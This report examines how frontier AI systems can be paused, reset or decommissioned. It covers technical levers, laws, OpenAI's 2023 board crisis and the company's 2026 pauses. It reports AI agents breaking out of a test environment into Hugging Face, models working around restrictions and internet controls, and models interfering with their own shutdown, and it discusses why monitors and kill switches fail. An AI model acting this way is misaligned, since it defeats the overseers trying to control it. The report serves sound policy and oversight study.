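# Powers to Pause, Reset and Decommission Powerful AI Systems

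## What it takes to stop an AI system

Powers to pause, reset and decommission an AI system let people decide whether it keeps running, and in what form. The people who operate the system day to day hold these powers by default. An oversight body is a person or group, separate from the operators, with authority to overrule them. It can be a company's board of directors, a trust, a regulator, a government minister or an international authority. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

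Public debate tends to treat stopping an AI system as a matter of building a "kill switch", a loose name for any mechanism that stops one quickly. The idea gained ground in 2026. In June, the US government gave the developer Anthropic ninety minutes to bar foreign nationals from two of its models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). In July, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Members of Congress introduced kill-switch bills, and in September the governor of California ordered a panel of experts to study the idea. But Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at UC San Diego, said that nobody yet knows what a kill switch would technically mean for a large language model (KPBS, *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*).

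### How a frontier model runs

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To run it, an operator loads a copy of the weights onto a group of specialised chips, which compute a response to each request, a process called inference. Each copy can serve a limited number of users at once, so the developer loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, often in several data centres, and software spreads requests among them. If one machine stops running, its requests can go to another. Data centres also have backup systems to save work during an outage (The Indian Express, 2026).

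Requests reach the model by several routes. Some people use the developer's own app. Businesses connect their software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and some buy access from a cloud company that resells it. The developer's staff may also use the model to write code or run experiments. Closing every outside route would leave this internal deployment running.

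An AI agent also has a harness, a program that gives the model its instructions and memory and connects it to tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere online. If OpenAI cuts off the connection, the harness can call a model from Anthropic, then one from a cloud company, then one from China. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. That follows only if another available model is good enough for the task. If only one frontier model has the dangerous ability, the agent loses that ability when the model is cut off, even if the harness keeps running.

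So long as a model's weights stay on machines that its developer owns or rents, the developer controls the software through which users' requests pass and can cut off access there. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "there's no single plug to pull," which is true of the hardware but understates this control. Anthropic, for example, withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality within the ninety minutes. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal note of July 2026, says that third-party data centres host nearly all current AI systems, and that disconnecting users from a data centre, or closing it, is effective. Copies on local devices or on a customer's own premises are harder to stop, because the shutdown command has to reach the device, and the owner may have disabled it.

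### From throttling to decommissioning

Stopping can mean six different things. The table runs from the power that is easiest to undo to the one that is hardest.

| Power | Meaning | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Limit a system's speed, users, computing power or capabilities without stopping it | A developer halves the number of requests each customer may send per hour | Lifting the limit |
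| Pause | Stop training, release or use for a time, keeping the model intact | A company suspends a training run while it investigates a security breach | Resuming from the same point |
| Reset (rollback) | Replace the running system with an earlier version or state | An operator puts last month's version back after a faulty update | Reinstalling the later version, if somebody kept it |
| Archive | Take a model out of use while keeping its weights and records | A developer closes an old model to customers and stores the weights | Reloading the weights, finding chips and restoring the software around the model |
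| Repurpose | End the original use and allow a different, usually narrower one | A public chatbot becomes a test subject for safety researchers only | Reopening the old use, and reversing any retraining done for the new one |
| Decommission | End use for good, whether the weights are kept or deleted | A regulator orders a model out of service and its weights deleted | A reversal of the decision; impossible once every copy is gone |

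The order is rough. Repurposing ranks below archiving because retraining may alter the weights and new users come to rely on the new use, but a developer that has kept an untouched copy of the original can undo either measure. Decommissioning a system while keeping its weights is technically the same as archiving it, except that the body making the decision intends it to be final. Stored copies therefore matter a good deal to an overseer that wants to be able to reverse its decisions, but a thief could steal a stored copy of a dangerous model, or later management could put it back into use.

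Stopping a model may have effects that are hard to undo for the people who rely on it, even when the model itself is easy to restart. If a business processes its orders through a model and the model is paused for a day, restarting it does not recover the orders lost in the meantime.

### The levels at which a stop can act

In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide to ways of stopping an AI system. It sorts them by level, from chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let a system act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown order and need not be the model's developer. At every level, some actions are narrowly targeted and others are broad. Perez's map of a running agent is a useful companion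 because it shows who typically controls each site and what a halt there leaves running.

A chip maker or regulator could in principle stop an AI system by withholding permission for its chips to operate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such an "operating license" in 2024. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which thousands of small security circuits are spread throughout each chip. Each circuit generates a unique number and sends it to an authoriser, who uses a secret key to issue a licence in reply. Without a recent licence, the circuit disables essential parts of the chip. The design relies on withholding licences because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that somebody has shielded and kept offline in an unknown place. The method is not selective, since a chip without a licence stops working for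 every model and user.

Hardware-enabled controls are also not ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology behind each possible intervention and rates these controls "low", meaning that not even functional prototypes exist. Axios reports more hopefully that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against tampering. A related proposal of October 2026, which two of its proponents explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, would replace today's AI chips with ones that run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. That would halt development for about a decade but leave every model already in service running.

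The data centre is a far more practical place to act. Its operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole building, and the electricity utility can cut the supply. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to restrictions at this level. But shutting down a whole centre also cuts off every other customer with work there, and Perez warns that a power cut may corrupt the logs investigators need afterwards.

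Network operators and cloud companies can cut connections between machines, by blocking one internet address for an hour or disconnecting a great many at once. The most extreme option is the internet shutdown that Nguyen described, which would itself do enormous damage.

A model's developer ordinarily controls it and can stop it from producing anything more. Instructions the model has already issued may still take effect, because the harness often runs on another firm's servers and can continue to carry them out.

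Control is finest at the level of user access. A developer can close one account or its entire API, and a business that has deployed an agent can revoke the agent's permissions. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Perez warns more generally that when an operator cuts an agent's access to one tool, the agent's program may retry, use another tool or find another route.

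None of these interventions undoes what an agent has already done, such as sending emails, making payments or changing database entries. This is one reason speed matters, and why the broadest stop is not always the best one. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, a developer can shut out a criminal who misuses a commercial model by blocking an address or an account, whereas an agent that has escaped its test environment without the company noticing may call for several broad measures at once. Before giving an order, an official would need to know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The official cannot assume that a system will obey, because tests have found some models interfering with their own shutdown.

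### Why nobody can recall published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. After that, no mechanism that works through the developer's servers can stop other people from running the model on their own computers. The developer can delete its copies, take down the download page and withdraw the licence, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can keep using the model, copy it, or train it further to remove its safeguards. The same is true of anyone who steals unpublished weights. Barnett and colleagues call preventing the use of such weights "very challenging" and note that authorities could avoid the problem by preventing the model from being trained.

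Some control remains after a model is published. The largest models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so pressure on data centres and cloud companies can still limit who runs them at scale. That pressure does little against small models or patient users. Researchers have also proposed models that run only on particular hardware or that resist further training, but Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of both as low. They give high readiness ratings to limits on open release and to controlled access for selected users. An oversight body therefore has to make its main choice before publication. The law does not yet reflect this, even for the websites that distribute models, which are an obvious bottleneck. Perez found no legal instrument in his survey that addressed them.

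### Who may order a stop, and what stops

That survey covers forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, sorts them by who may bring about a halt and what it targets. A public authority may have the power to order a halt, a private company may have a duty to carry one out, or the law may require a built-in ability to stop. The target may be a system in operation, a service or its use, a product's presence on the market, or a decision to develop or deploy a model. Only seven of the forty contain any binding requirement to stop. Three of those target a system in operation, and the other four target a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or revoking a customer's right to use the system.

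Two South Korean statutes show why it matters whether a power targets an AI system or the company providing it. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" of a system to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and the developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. Under the newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, the science minister may order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. That order can affect only the company's provision of the system, and whether anything stops depends on what the violation was.

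Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the responsible state agency may also require its suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility in any national instrument he examined. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button on high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it.

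California's AI Transparency Act is much narrower. For example, if a business that licenses an image generator modifies it so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. The business must then stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else. The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI cover the most powerful models but are not binding. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in certain competitive situations. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches its highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On Perez's reading, neither policy provides for halting a model that is already running.

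### Five questions about any power to stop

A body may be unable to stop an AI system despite having the formal power to do so, or may manage to stop one without that power. Five questions help to distinguish these cases: whether the body has legal authority, information, technical means, the capacity to absorb the losses from stopping, and a defined way to restart.

The authority to stop an AI system is often missing. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes a small version of the problem, in which a business buys software containing a model and it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may switch the model off. Perez studied the problem more broadly by having two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 percent of them, nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases a stop was feasible but no mechanism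 for it existed, and the missing mechanism was legal in 506 cases and technical in 126. However, these totals depend on a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Among agentic systems, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to 5. Those numbers are small and come from an exploratory breakdown, but agentic systems are the closest in the data to the powerful systems this report covers.

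An overseer also has to know that something has gone wrong. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and add that an overseer who does not understand a system will miss some kinds of failure however often it reviews the records. Detection is hard even for developers. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, and the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial. A board or regulator that depends on the company's reports can learn of a failure only if the company has detected and reported it.

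A regulator has the technical means to stop an AI system if it controls the levers described above or has reliable power over the people who do. Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight, which reviews and directs, from control, which acts on the system before or while it runs. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if some means of control supports it. A regulator need not own a data centre, but it must know whom to call and have reason to think they will act.

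Stopping an AI system costs money and can cause wider disruption. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt businesses' work overnight, and the article notes that smaller firms are more likely to depend on a single model. A company board must also consider lost revenue and competitors who keep going. A body that cannot absorb such losses, or the anger they cause, will hesitate to stop a system even when it clearly has the power to do so.

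Restarting receives the least attention in law. None of the instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a halted system may run again. Without criteria for restarting, a pause can become a permanent ban, or end as soon as the pressure to resume grows strong enough. How the system is stopped also matters, because whoever decides on a restart needs the model and its records intact. Of the American proposals Perez reviews, only the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026, would require developers to preserve both the weights and the operating data when an official orders a stop.

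## OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but the decision failed because most of the staff and the main investor opposed it and could carry on the work elsewhere. The directors did not order the company to stop any model. But a board that can replace a company's management could stop one indirectly, by appointing a chief executive willing to give an order that the old one would not.

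Most of the detail about Altman's dismissal comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several people involved in the dismissal testified under oath. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The outcome did not depend on whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

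### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders came to think that they needed far more computing power, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board governed both, and its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all humanity. The independent directors, who made up most of the board after the dismissal, held no shares, according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement.

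A nonprofit has no owners who can overrule its board. Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the managers and may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had believed the structure could resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

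OpenAI also depended heavily on Microsoft. In three deals between 2019 and 2023, Microsoft provided $13 billion, custom-built supercomputers and cloud services, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In return, it received OpenAI's know-how, a share of the profits and a licence to sell products built on the technology. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it already had much of what it would need to continue OpenAI's work if the staff joined it.

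### From dismissal to return

The board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research centre. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document ending Altman's employment, as Field recounted in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026).

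The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. It said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including the director of research.

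Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return and a merger with Anthropic. By Sunday night they had decided against taking him back. They said publicly that they stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that evening Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new Microsoft research team, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

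On Monday 20 November, 700 employees threatened to leave. Their letter eventually had more than 750 signatures, from a staff of about 770 according to press reports at the time. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. According to press reports, employees were also waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. It is therefore unclear from the number of signatures how far the staff acted out of loyalty to Altman and how far out of concern for their shares.

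The board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman on Tuesday 21 November. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him on the new board. Sutskever later testified that he supported Altman's return because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

### Why the decision did not hold

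The board explained too little to persuade anyone who doubted it. Nadella testified that he had no warning and could not get clear answers from directors afterwards, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale completed a review for a committee of the new board. OpenAI published only a summary, which said the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also found that the old board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns.

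OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that Taylor, by then the board's chairman, said the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security. The trial made that account look incomplete. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. According to Field, the alleged pattern of lying or omission that led to the dismissal also covered OpenAI's safety processes and the release of products such as ChatGPT. In testimony covered by ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the directors. The directors doubted that Altman would tell them what they needed to know. If they were right, they could not have relied on him to report a dangerous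 model, though none of this shows that they thought a particular model was too dangerous to run.

But the board had not checked its evidence well. Its main document was a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the independent directors' request. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people it named, because "it didn't occur to me". One passage concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, yet he called the final process rushed and the board inexperienced.

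The board also lacked a successor it could count on. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling employees that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal, but Murati said nothing. The directors then considered making Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the head of OpenAI as well, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Sutskever opposed a merger with Anthropic and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

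The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. Employees who objected to the dismissal no longer had to find new jobs individually. The whole staff could threaten to leave together and continue much the same work with Microsoft's money and computers. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost nearly everyone who could run it.

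### Whether any board could have succeeded

On one reading, the board had a workable power and used it badly. It could have questioned the people named in Sutskever's memo, prepared a fuller statement, secured Murati's public support and spoken to Microsoft before announcing the firing. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that WilmerHale concluded the board had not realised the firing would "destabilize" the company. Better preparation might have exposed that misjudgment before the announcement.

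However, the directors had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the board's discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear". A full inquiry would have involved executives who reported to Altman, any of whom might have warned him. Consulting Microsoft first would have given OpenAI's largest investor an informal veto, which the nonprofit structure was meant to prevent. Some of the board's mistakes were avoidable, such as failing to support the dismissal with examples once it was public. Others came from the difficulty of investigating a chief executive who controls the staff and much of the information.

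The opposite reading is that no board could have overcome the interests this one faced. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate-governance scholar at Harvard, made a similar argument in the Harvard Business Review soon after Altman's return (summarised by Board Agenda). He held that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives, and that ordinary corporate governance does not do this. He thought even an inventive structure would struggle against what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", in which a company gradually gives up its social commitments for profit. He knew of no design that prevents it. Directors' independence from investors is not enough, he argued, because a director with no shares may still have little reason to pursue the mission. He suggested incentives tied to the social goal and outside scrutiny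 of boards' decisions. Anthropic's trust, which can appoint directors, is another attempt to solve the problem.

Tallarita also thought companies might do better to make safety profitable than to have a board resist the pursuit of profit. His last recommendation concerned "cognitive distance", the gap between how AI developers and outsiders see the risks. He argued that the old board may have had too little distance because it had too many AI experts. Later testimony only partly supports him. Sutskever, the director closest to the staff, badly misjudged their reaction, which fits Tallarita's concern about insiders. But Sutskever also said that he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before the 2023 crisis and that the board lacked experience in board matters, which outsiders with more distance would not have supplied.

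The two readings differ on whether a fuller explanation would have changed the staff's minds. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* raised the question after a 2025 book gave the reasons in more detail. Murati's conduct is some evidence that a fuller explanation would not have worked, since she already knew the reasons best and was not won over. On the Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, and she had supplied many of their complaints herself. She still hoped Nadella would help undo the decision, and she signed the employees' letter. She might have acted differently if the board had secured her agreement in advance, and other employees might have followed her. On balance, a well-prepared board would have had a better chance, but probably not a good one while Microsoft was willing to hire everybody.

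### Removing a leader and stopping a model

Dismissing a chief executive has some advantages as a way of stopping an AI system. The board can act because it no longer trusts the chief executive, without having to understand how the system works or prove that it is dangerous. A new chief executive can then review every model, including those that only the company's staff use.

Replacing a chief executive is slow, though, and depends on many people. Someone acceptable has to take the job, and enough staff must stay to carry out the new leader's orders. OpenAI's board had not achieved this after five days. An AI agent that is already causing harm may need to be stopped within minutes, and a fight over who runs the company does not stop it. Such a fight could even make the system less safe if the engineers who monitor it are preparing to resign.

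A direct order to pause one model might have met less resistance, because it would not have threatened Altman's job or the company's existence. A few engineers could have carried it out, and the board could have reversed it later. But customers would have lost the service at once, and Microsoft had its own interest in the technology through its licence. Nadella testified that if OpenAI imploded, the technology would not simply disappear. The events of 2023 did not show whether the board could have made Microsoft withdraw a model from its own cloud, or whether employees would have obeyed an order to pause one.

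The events of November 2023 show that a board needs to decide in advance how much damage it will accept. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these were such circumstances. Both had voted for the dismissal days earlier without agreeing on how much damage to the company they would accept. A board ordering a pause would face the same disagreement as soon as customers and investors began to lose money.

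The board had not set conditions for Altman's return in advance. It settled them under the threat of mass resignation, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors did not seem to have the same kind of safety experience. The nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI after the company's restructuring in 2025. But in April 2026 Olson wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the board's new members were pressing the company harder for investor returns. She saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal.

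## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the pauses of 2026

After Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, OpenAI's new board created a Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who can hold back a model without dismissing anyone. The committee's power to delay a release is well documented, and its chair has testified to using it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also stopped or slowed work on models that only its own staff were training or testing, but it did not attribute any of those decisions to the committee in its announcements.

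### From advice to a power of delay

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body. Its first task, according to OpenAI, was to evaluate the company's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. Altman was a member until September 2024. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported both his departure and the committee's new authority.

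OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named the committee's four members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who had stayed on from the old board; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests before each major release, and they could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. They held this authority "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether the four could delay a launch that the other directors wanted.

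OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from several departments, which assesses a model's risks and the safeguards against them. The group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's (2025) paper for that year's AI summit in Paris. The directors therefore learn about a model's risks largely from the executives who would release it, although OpenAI promised the directors regular contact with safety and security staff.

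### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object to a revised plan after OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains that state's conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its main terms.

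Both agreements keep the committee inside the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model's measured risk is low enough for release under the company's own rules. California also required a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

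On those matters the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the two, so a shareholder could complain that they had given profit too little weight. OpenAI's charter removes that complaint when the directors delay a model for safety reasons. The delay still costs just as much money, and investors and staff can still object, as they did in 2023.

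The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he may attend all the board's meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other nonprofit director must also stay off the corporation's board. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

That power is weaker than it looks, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of legal and AI-safety advocates, also noted that investors can remove the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition feared that the warrant would make the committee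 favour speed when deciding whether to release a model.

### Who can enforce the agreements

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main enforcers. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In California, disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could step in if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

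OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. It must give at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice.

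These duties do more to protect the committee's legal position than to show how it works. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to report safety incidents when they happen, or to disclose when the committee has halted a model or declined to halt one. It also does not let the attorney general halt a model directly. If the committee failed, an official would have to learn of the problem at a meeting or from the press, and then persuade OpenAI or a judge to act.

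Some critics doubted the arrangement from the start. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. LAist reported that OpenAI did not answer questions from the news site CalMatters about how it would keep the foundation independent. Testimony the following spring partly addressed Weissman's objection.

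### Two formal delays

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that he recalled no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power works. It also supports the idea that an order about one model meets less resistance than an attempt to replace the chief executive. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented a serious mistake or asked for a few more days of testing. Kolter also testified before the summer's pauses, which involved models that were not awaiting release.

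### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI had built one of these models to work on its own for very long periods, and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. The model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions that had made earlier models give up. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused staff access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. Researchers continued to work on the model. They turned its failures into new tests, trained it to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

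OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged what they missed to be low severity. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published the account. It gave no figures for the replay, stated no standard that the model had to meet, and did not name who made either decision.

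The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the tests. Not For Private Gain's September assessment (2026) reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its cybersecurity tests within days. One of its teams had noticed part of the problem in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was.

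Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that let them run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon opened a more limited route for running code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also quarantined the weights of the model most responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

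Meanwhile, tests of an unreleased model called Astra led OpenAI to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while other work on the model could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

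After the two-week pause, OpenAI still held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but it continued smaller runs to study how models behaved and to test the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The conditions for restarting were clearer than they had been for the long-running model, because OpenAI described the isolation and monitoring it now required. But it also wanted "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" and did not say how much would be enough.

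Several executives defended the slowdown in public. Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", and the safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Neither remark shows who ordered the slowdown.

OpenAI said that the new security work had been very expensive and had delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring required about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts estimated the investigation of the attack had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. OpenAI could absorb these sums, but it had decided for itself when and how much to pause. An oversight body that imposed a stop would have to persuade the company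 to bear costs it had not chosen.

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

A wider pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. As worded, the pause did not appear to cover less capable models or work without tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026),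 instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition is hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on the company's own confidence and sets no test for the safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to the pause by 7 October.

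OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Presumably it would have to do so before OpenAI revived the release. A decision about a release fell clearly within the committee's authority, but the reports attributed this one to the company.

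### Does the committee's authority reach training?

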